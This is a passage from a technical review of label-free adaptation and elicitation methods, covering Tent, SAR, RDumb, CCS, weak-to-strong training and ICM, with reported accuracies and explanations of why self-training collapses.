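Most of the improvement comes from the new means and standard deviations. The entropy step adds 3.0 of the 26.5 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and 5.3 of the 29.9 on CIFAR-100-C.

Tent also depended on the network being reasonably accurate to begin with. A network trained on house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, which Tent cut to 10.0% in one pass. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on house numbers, which Tent raised to 79.8%. A method that also trained on the labelled handwritten digits reached 38.7%.

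### Small batches, mixed corruptions and ordered streams

In the Tent experiments, images arrived in large shuffled batches. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), Niu, Wu and colleagues tried three other kinds of stream: one image at a time, a mixture of all 15 corruptions, and images sorted by class.

All three cases cause problems for batch normalization, which computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ across the batch. A single image gives a poor estimate, a mixture of snow and blur gives an average that fits neither, and a batch of only cats gives the statistics of cats. Group normalization and layer normalization avoid this by computing the statistics within each image. Niu and colleagues tested networks with each type of normalization at the highest severity, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They built their own method,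 SAR, for the networks with group or layer normalization.

| Network | Stream | Unadapted accuracy | Tent | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One image at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | |
| | Mixed corruptions | 18.0% | 2.3% | |
| | Sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | |
| Group normalization | One image at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% |
| | Mixed corruptions | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| | Sorted by class | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% |
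| Vision transformer (layer normalization) | One image at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| | Mixed corruptions | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| | Sorted by class | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |

With a thousand classes, an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. Tent can fail on particular corruptions even where it helps on average. On the sorted stream, it raised the vision transformer's accuracy on out-of-focus images from 29.1% to 54.4% but lowered it on snow from 15.8% to 7.7%.

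Niu and colleagues found that, on images with severe noise, a network with group normalization came to put nearly every image in the same class. The size of the gradient jumped as this began, then fell to almost zero. A collapsed network therefore gets hardly any signal that could move it out of that state. With moderate noise, the gradient stayed stable and the network did well.

SAR has three parts, meant to keep large gradients from wrecking the network:

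- **A filter.** Images with an entropy above 0.4 × ln 1000 = 2.76 nats don't count. This is much looser than FixMatch's threshold of 0.95, since a prediction spread evenly over 15 classes has an entropy of 2.71 nats and passes.
- **A sharpness-aware step.** SAR finds the small change in the parameters that would raise the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours settings at which entropy stays low even if the parameters shift a little.
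- **A reset.** SAR restores the original parameters when a running average of the entropy falls below a small value, which suggests collapse.

On the sorted stream, the vision transformer averaged 47.6% accuracy with plain entropy minimization. Adding the filter raised this to 53.1%, adding the sharpness-aware step raised it to 54.5%, and adding the reset raised it to 58.2%. The reset's entire gain came from snow, where accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1%, and frost, where it rose from 22.1% to 48.3%.

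SAR can still do worse than no adaptation. With group normalization on the sorted stream, its accuracy on snow was 23.9%, against 40.4% for the unadapted network. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes a successor that adds two penalties on the network's internal features to counter collapse there too.

### Streams of millions of images

A method can also look stable because the test ends too early. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 27 streams with 7.5 million images each, ten times the length of the usual test. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. Press and colleagues chose the severities to keep an unadapted network's accuracy nearly constant throughout a stream, at about 34%, 17% or 2%, so a fall in accuracy during a run can't be due to harder images.

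They tested Tent and several later methods. ETA uses the same entropy threshold as SAR, gives more weight to confident predictions and skips those that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values. CoTTA learns from a teacher network and returns 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. Press and colleagues' own method, RDumb, is ETA with a complete reset every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream for a network with batch normalization:

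| Method | Usual test, 750,000 images | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

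ETA came second on the usual test but did far worse than no adaptation on the long medium stream. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ without any entropy step beat Tent, CoTTA and ETA on all the long streams. EATA still performed well on these streams, but with a vision transformer on the medium streams its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted network and 50.2% for RDumb. Doubling EATA's penalty lowered its accuracy to 16.5%.

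Resetting works because adaptation is fast. On each of the corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes only a short period of poor predictions. Even with resets, adaptation can do harm: on the hard streams, one of the nine networks they tested was slightly less accurate with RDumb than without adaptation (8.0% against 9.3%).

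Long streams don't always cause a failure. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Tent did not collapse even after 100 million images.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Press and colleagues reproduced both outcomes in a toy model with two classes of points in the plane. The classes differ along one direction, and the corruption adds noise mostly at right angles to it. The model can adjust only the scales of its two inputs. Entropy falls when predictions move away from 50%, and the model can achieve this by relying more on either the direction that separates the classes or the noise. When the noise had a variance of 4, adaptation found an accurate setting and stayed there. When the variance was 25, the model passed through an accurate setting and continued to one with low entropy and low accuracy.

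Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, looked for the same pattern in a full-sized network. They first tested the usual explanation, that entropy minimization works because it reinforces predictions that are already right. They removed the 45% of adaptation images that the network initially classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten predictions, the gain was 7.88 points.

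An entropy step on any one of these images strengthens a wrong answer, so the gain must come from the step's effect on other images through the shared parameters. Press and colleagues traced the gain to the network's embeddings, the internal features from which its last layer computes the class scores. They ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on many corrupted datasets and measured how tightly the embeddings of the test images clustered and how far the cluster centres lay from the average embeddings of the same classes on clean images.

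| Phase | Clustering | Distance from clean embeddings | Correlation with change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Tighter | Hardly changes | Clustering: 0.70 |
| Accuracy falls | Tighter | Grows | Distance: −0.79 |

Clustering improved in both phases in more than 98% of cases. At first, entropy minimization pulls each image toward others like it while the clusters stay close to where clean images of their class lie. Later the clusters drift away. Tent does not retrain the last layer, which still classifies images by where each class lay in training, so a tight cluster in the wrong place probably gets a wrong class with high confidence. The evidence for this account is correlational and comes from Press and colleagues' measurements on 16 broad classes with one type of network.

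### When a whole batch favours one class

Kang and Guo studied collapse in vision-language models such as CLIP, which compare an image's features with those of a phrase for each class. Corruption makes the image features more alike. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity between two images' features was 0.79 (1 means they point the same way), and heavy noise raised it to 0.92. If the features are similar enough, the model can assign every image to the same class. Kang and Guo prove that this happens if all the features lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction and the leading class's similarity to that direction exceeds every other class's by more than $2\varepsilon$.

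The measured similarities are far from this extreme. Their average is 0.92, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 0.29 and the leading class would need a lead of more than 0.57, which is probably unrealistic. The proof therefore describes a limiting case, and the evidence for collapse under ordinary corruption comes from experiments.

A second result holds however the batch came to agree. Suppose every image in a batch has the same top class. For any prediction $p$, the entropy is an average of the values $-\ln p_k$, and none of these is smaller than $-\ln \max_k p_k$. Therefore

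$$H(p) \ge -\ln \max_k p_k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_k p_k \ge e^{-H(p)} .$$

Averaging over the batch, and using the fact that the average of $e^{-H}$ is at least $e$ to the minus average of $H$, gives

$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge e^{-\bar H},$$

where $\bar p_{k^*}$ is the average probability of the shared top class and $\bar H$ the average entropy.

| Average entropy (nats) | Least possible share of the top class |
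|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 |

Once every image in the batch has the same top class, lowering the entropy to 0.1 puts at least 90.5% of the average probability on that class, whatever the images show. A good classifier can also have an entropy of 0.1, but its images have different top classes, so the bound doesn't apply to the batch. Kang and Guo argue that the images keep the same top class because each entropy step raises an image's top logit the most. But their argument assumes that each image's logits can move separately, and in a real network the images share parameters.

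Their correction, CAMA, adds a form of distribution alignment. It minimizes

$$\bar H + \lambda \sum_k \bar p_k \ln\frac{\bar p_k}{\pi_k},$$

where $\pi$ is a reference class balance and the sum is zero when the batch's average prediction matches it. CAMA estimates $\pi$ from the first few batches, before any update. Each image gives its top class a weight of 1, its second a weight of 1/2, its third 1/3, and so on. CAMA averages these weights over the images and flattens the result. It uses ranks because corruption distorts the probabilities more. CAMA then sets $\lambda$ so that the two terms pull about equally hard, and lowers it if the batch is small relative to the number of classes.

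Kang and Guo prove that if all predictions in a batch are identical and $\lambda$ is above 1, the best solution gives every class some probability. The guarantee weakens as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and disappears at 1. CAMA's rule for small batches moves a $\lambda$ above 1 closer to 1, but never all the way. The guarantee covers only class balance, not whether the predictions are correct.

The experiments used seven vision-language models and three benchmarks at the highest severity. These are the average accuracies for one version of CLIP:

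| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.2% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Tent | 62.0% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| Best earlier method | 73.9% | 44.5% | 32.4% |
| CAMA | 79.5% | 48.8% | 34.9% |

Tent slightly raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 84.8% on weather corruptions but fell from 44.7% to 24.0% on noise. With six of the seven models, Tent collapsed on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions, where it assigned on average between 61% and 96% of the images to the same class, although each class made up only 10% of the images. CAMA kept this share between 10% and 13%, and it had the best accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

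These tests suit the method well. The flattening keeps any class in $\pi$ from being more than about 1.17 times as common as another, and in the CIFAR benchmarks all classes are equally common. CAMA's estimate did almost as well as the true class balance (79.46% against 79.55% on CIFAR-10-C), but this is weak evidence about data with unequal classes. On streams where neighbouring images tend to share a class, CAMA needs a memory of earlier images. The main tests also reset the model whenever the corruption changed. Without resets, CAMA stayed within 0.6 points of its usual accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but the stream was about a fiftieth as long as those in *RDumb*.

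### Knowing when to stop

Wang and colleagues wrote that online adaptation needs no stopping rule and can continue as long as data arrive. The later results show that it does need one, but the number of steps before accuracy peaks varies with the data, and without labels nobody can see the peak. Each of the signals that remain has a drawback:

| Signal | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Average entropy | Low in an accurate, confident network and in a collapsed one |
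| Tightness of clusters | Improves while accuracy rises and while it falls |
| Distance from clean embeddings | Needs the training data or similar images |
| Size of the adapted weights | Grows noticeably only after accuracy has collapsed |
| Share of the most-predicted class | Also high when most images really do show one class |

Resetting on a schedule avoids the question, but someone has to choose the interval. Press and colleagues chose 1,000 steps using labelled images with four corruptions that they kept out of the main test. Accuracy on those images was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.0% with 500, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, so the choice mattered little between 500 and 2,000 steps. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every stream.

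Another approach is to estimate accuracy without labels. *The Entropy Enigma* does this by adapting the network for 1,000 steps and counting how many of 1,000 images change class, with more weight on those that the network was confident about. A network whose embeddings are already well clustered should change few answers. A curve fitted on labelled images converts the count into an accuracy. Over 23 datasets, the estimate was off by 5.75 points on average and by 21.6 points on the worst dataset. The next best method was off by 8.17 points on average. The estimate is of the network's accuracy before adapting, which helps in deciding whether to trust it on new data but doesn't show when accuracy peaks during adaptation. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, which estimates accuracy during adaptation from how often predictions made with dropout differ.

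A few labels from the current stream would catch the worst failures. With 100 labelled images, a measured accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 1% but not to find the step at which a slow decline begins. Conditions may also change while someone labels the images, for example from fog to rain.

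## Does the recipe elicit what language models know?

Test-time adaptation starts from a classifier trained on labelled examples of the task. A pretrained language model hasn't had that training, but it has learned from text covering most of the facts and concepts the task needs. Elicitation means getting the model to use that knowledge. Several methods try to do this without labels, using techniques from semi-supervised learning: encouraging confident predictions, checking consistency and preventing collapse. The best of them nearly match training on true labels on small benchmarks with balanced classes, but fall well short on larger or messier datasets.

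### A probe for yes-no questions

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues from the first section, has a language model read each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe, which is a small linear classifier, then uses the model's activations to give the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The sum of the probe's consistency and confidence losses is the same whether a confident answer is right or wrong.

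The tie extends to the whole dataset. Reversing the sign of every number in the probe turns each probability $p$ into $1-p$. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ sum to one, they swap places and the loss stays the same. Training therefore can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose between the two readings, reporting whichever gave the higher accuracy. This takes very little information from the labels, but it means that no score can fall below 50%, and on 400 test questions a useless probe would average about 52%. They also describe a way to choose the reading without labels, in principle.

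A probe can also achieve a perfect loss by looking only at the last word and giving every "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "No" statement 0, which amounts to always answering "yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Because the probe is linear, its average log-odds are then equal for the two groups. This rules out that solution, which would require higher log-odds on every "Yes" statement than on its "No" partner. The subtraction works as a loose assumption about class balance, much like distribution alignment.

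Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, in which they balanced the two answers. These are the average accuracies over five language models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The same, with the cut-off moved so that half the answers fall on each side | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on true labels | 83.7% |

Balancing the model's answers gained 4.4 points without any probe. CCS added slightly less than that on top of balancing, closing about a quarter of the remaining gap to the labelled probe. On one of the five models, CCS was two points worse than the balanced answers.

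The more distinctive result came from a test in which Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, to make the model imitate the errors. Most of their models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations still contained right answers that were missing from its outputs.

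Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS can learn a feature other than truth that satisfies its loss equally well, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement.

### A confidence loss against a weak teacher's errors

CCS leaves the language model unchanged, but the next method trains it on labels from a less capable model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used this method as an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise models that know more than they do. They trained a small model on true labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a large model on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on true labels was recovered. If the small model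 scores 60%, and the large one scores 90% with true labels and 75% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

Training on the weak labels alone teaches the student some of its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own view:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x),\,f(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat f_t(x),\,f(x)\big).$$

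Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that a statement is true, $f_w(x)$ is the weak model's, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The second term is an ordinary hard pseudo-label. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first 20% of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Training on the two terms is equivalent to training on one mixed target, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f_t$. Suppose the weak model gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and the student's pseudo-label is 1. The target then rises from 0.3 at the start of training to 0.825 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.75. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, the target is always closer to the student's pseudo-label than to the opposite label, however confident the weak model is in the opposite label. The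 weak labels therefore have only a short time to steer the student toward the task, on which it must then outperform the weak model.

Unlike FixMatch's fixed threshold of 0.95, the threshold $t$ changes from batch to batch so that exactly half of the predictions are above it. If the student gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being true, their pseudo-labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, even though all four probabilities are above 0.5. This rule assumes balanced classes, as Burns and colleagues say. They balanced their datasets, and say that for unequal classes the split should come from the weak model's predictions. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

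Even with balanced data, forcing each batch to split evenly causes some errors. A random batch of 32 contains 16 true statements on average but rarely exactly 16. If the student ranked every statement perfectly, about 7% of its pseudo-labels would still be wrong.

On 22 text-classification datasets, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its teacher's mistakes. This is the reverse of confirmation bias, because the student's own predictions were better than the labels and strengthening them removed errors.

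The gain depended on that advantage. When the student was only a little larger than its teacher, the confidence loss did slightly worse than training on the weak labels alone. It also helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models score worse even with true labels. Two other tasks needed different methods. On chess puzzles, passing labels up through models of intermediate size worked best. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The best method there was to train the student on the replies first, without the preferences, which raised that share by 10 to 20 points.

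Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept and say that none works in every setting. They also warn that today's models learned from text in which people answer similar questions, so their knowledge may be easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. They checked their methods against true labels many times during development, though they held back the largest model and about half of the datasets.

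*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence loss on GPT-2 models and found only a slight gain. It kept the loss's weight at 0.2 because the loss was unstable with small batches. The forced even split is one plausible cause of that instability, since the classes in a small batch are more often far from evenly balanced.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

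Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the weak labels as well. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D),$$

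where $P$ is the model's probability for label $y_i$ when the prompt contains the other examples with their labels, and $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other.

The first term resembles the pseudo-label loss, which is also a sum of log-probabilities of the model's preferred answers. But ICM leaves out the example it is scoring, so the model has to predict that example's label from the other labeled examples and can't just memorize it, as a network trained on its own pseudo-label can.

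Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Labelling them false, true, false, true is logically consistent and fits a single idea. So does labelling them true, false, true, false, if "harmless" is taken to mean "harmful". CCS could not distinguish such opposite labellings. ICM can, because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty and so assigns the first labelling a higher probability.

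Trying every possible labelling is infeasible, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to eight examples.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled examples that a consistency rule links to labelled ones.
3. It puts the other labelled examples in the prompt and takes the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
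5. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines slowly.

The fifth step behaves like a confidence threshold. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha$ = 50. If we use the score as written and ignore the new label's effect on the others, a label with a probability of 0.95 lowers the score by 50 × 0.051 = 2.6. After 100 steps $T$ is 1.8, and ICM would keep this label about a quarter of the time. A label with a probability of 0.6 lowers the score by 25.5, and ICM would almost never keep it. Wen and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ to 30 or 20 when the search rejects too many labels, a choice they make without validation labels.

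The second term of the score has little weight by comparison. A contradictory pair adds 2 to $I(D)$, which affects the score only as much as a change of 0.04 in the summed log-probabilities. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the fourth step to repair them.

They tested ICM on Llama models with about 2,000 to 2,500 unlabelled training examples per benchmark. The tasks were to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct (GSM8K), whether a claim about a common misconception is true (TruthfulQA), which of two chatbot replies is better (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table compares ICM with training on the benchmark's own labels or, for Alpaca, on one person's judgement per example. The CCS figures are for the best layer of the network and the better of the two ways to read the probe's output.

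| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues write that they first suspected an error because the results looked too good. They reran the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and one co-author reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

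They then used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an assistant to score well on that reward model. When a different reward model scored the assistant, its average matched that of an assistant trained from human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and code. In direct tests of the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. It was 66% accurate on two hard test sets, where most of the others were close to guessing.

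ICM cannot find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems and declared the one that mentioned the sun to be better. ICM did no better than chance.

### What the coherence term contributes

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. To test whether the labels' accuracy alone explained the results, they compared ICM's labels with random ones of equal accuracy, made by flipping true labels. ICM's labels always worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. In the section on self-training, scattered errors were easier to correct than clustered ones, but here the more orderly errors did less harm, perhaps because the model has to infer the task from the prompt and randomly flipped labels make that harder.

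*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on four datasets about opinions and personal preferences. ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones on all four, by about eight points on the two datasets with the largest gains. On one of these two, the less coherent labels were no better than having no examples.

Without the consistency rule, ICM on Alpaca almost always collapsed to the same label for every example. The rule requires "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to have opposite labels, so exactly half of the labels must be true. This class balance follows from logic, whereas the weak-to-strong threshold relies on an assumption about the data. On TruthfulQA, collapse was rare even without the rule.

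Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why coherence helps. They measure how probable a whole set of answers is under the pretrained model, and express this as a cost $C$ in bits, where $2^{-C}$ is the probability. Given $N$ labelled examples, they choose the set of answers that maximizes

$$\text{accuracy on the labelled examples} - \sqrt{\frac{2C + \log_2 e + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

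where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 labels and $\delta$ = 0.05, a set of answers that costs 100 bits has a penalty of 0.32, and one that costs 1,000 bits has a penalty of 1.0. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available.

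This theorem is about semi-supervised learning. The penalty grows without limit as the number of labels $N$ approaches zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing without labels. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture for that case. Their condition also explains the poems, since a preference for the sun is improbable under the model's concept of a good poem.

### Simple baselines and larger datasets

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), including ICM coauthor Fabien Roger, tested which parts of ICM account for its performance. They tried several simpler substitutes, including a prompt whose examples have random labels. Such a prompt shows the model the task's format and subject but not which answers are correct. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored within a percentage point of prompts with true labels. On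 GSM8K, random labels reached about 61%, against 68% for true ones.

Another substitute was bootstrapping, which is self-training inside the prompt. The model first answers some questions without examples. Those answers label eight examples in the next prompt, and the model's answers to that prompt label 128 examples in the last one. Each set of examples has equal numbers of true and false labels, so bootstrapping also assumes a balance between the two. Keeping only the most confident answers, as classical self-training does, helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after several rounds.

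The table shows how much of the gap between an untrained model and one given true labels these methods closed, with the range over the datasets. In the last column, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, labels the next 512, and so on.

| Method | Examples in a prompt | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with the consistency rule | 83–100% | 91–99% |

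Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, although bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly. A reader replicating the work also reported, in the LessWrong discussion of the ICM paper, that consistency was the larger factor. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence about ICM than they seemed. Matching true labels is not a demanding test on these datasets, with fewer than 3,000 examples.

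Part of the gap was an artifact of prompt formatting. The prompts in the ICM experiments ended with a space, and Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words after a space. Removing it slightly improved the model's answers when the prompt had no examples, and improved them more when the prompt had randomly labelled examples.

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, its consistency rule used the true labels, requiring two answers to a question to get the same label if their true labels matched and different labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces all four to have the same label. If the model confidently labels one as false, the rule makes the other three labels correct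 too. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their own TruthfulQA figures have the same flaw.

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on true labels gained roughly 10 points. The self-labelling methods gained less, usually nothing, or collapsed to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Their explanation is that a large training run teaches the model something new, which its own labels can't do.

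Labelling all the examples once and keeping those labels fixed prevented the collapse. This agrees with the earlier finding that, for reasoning models, labels from a fixed version of the model keep training stable. But results with fixed labels didn't improve with more data either, and for one of the methods they were significantly worse than with refreshed labels on the small sets. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size.

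Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM's original results with the published code and settings that its creators confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Tent's accuracy rises and falls in a similar way, and with either method nobody can tell when to stop without labels. They therefore declined to report the peak as ICM's result.

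ICM also takes a lot of compute, because the model must score every label found so far at each step. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Data that look less like a benchmark

Shrivastava and colleagues describe their conditions as idealized. The classes were balanced, no other feature was more prominent than the truth, and every question had an objective answer. Many of the same people removed these conditions one at a time in a follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested CCS, other probes and several kinds of prompting, and used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which takes more compute.

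Canavan and colleagues first added an irrelevant feature to pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned a professor who favoured one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most prominent feature to the model. A correction designed for this problem in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) made no appreciable difference.

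Naturally occurring features did similar harm. When the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many probes avoided this. When the prompt asked whether a news comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

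If every solution in the training set is wrong, each "Yes" statement is false and each "No" statement is true, so the subtraction in CCS should also remove the information about truth. Yet CCS did at least as well as it did with balanced data. With only correct solutions it did significantly worse, as expected.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the group's own summary, adds that results were already poor with balanced data, partly because of irrelevant features such as length.

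In the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with an equal amount of political opinions, which have no right answer, and looked for methods that gave the opinions middling scores. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths. If both sets of scores had the same mean, the share would be 50% with equal standard deviations, and 94% with a standard deviation of 4 for the maths and 1 for the opinions. Every method without task labels stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had mainly learned to separate maths from politics, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to the artificial mixture.

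They then tried using labels from an easier task. One probe, trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 at ranking the command sequences on the larger Llama model, well above the methods that learned from unbalanced data. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced set. Another probe combined the loss on these labels with the CCS loss, which is close to ordinary semi-supervised learning except that the labels come from a different task. Combining losses or many probes sometimes did better but never reliably solved any of the three problems.

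Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong confidence loss. Even their label-free methods had some help from labels. The researchers chose which layer of the network to probe by its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K, and for label-free probes they took whichever reading of the output scored better. Neither aid would be available where people can't check the answers, and the researchers warn that a failure there could go unnoticed.

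## What happens when language models are rewarded for agreement or confidence?

Bootstrapping, described in the previous section, uses a model's own answers as labels, and reinforcement learning can use them to compute rewards. Developers usually train a language model to reason by having it write several solutions to a problem, comparing each final answer with the correct one, and making the solutions with the right answer more likely. When nobody has the correct answers, developers can instead reward a solution if it agrees with the model's other solutions or if the model was confident while writing it. Both rewards raise scores on many benchmarks, but they also make wrong answers more likely when the model already gives them often or confidently.

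### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the agreement reward in *TTRL* (2025). The title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that it has to answer, without their solutions. In a typical run, each question goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them. The most frequent one becomes the majority-vote pseudo-label.
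3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A training step on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.

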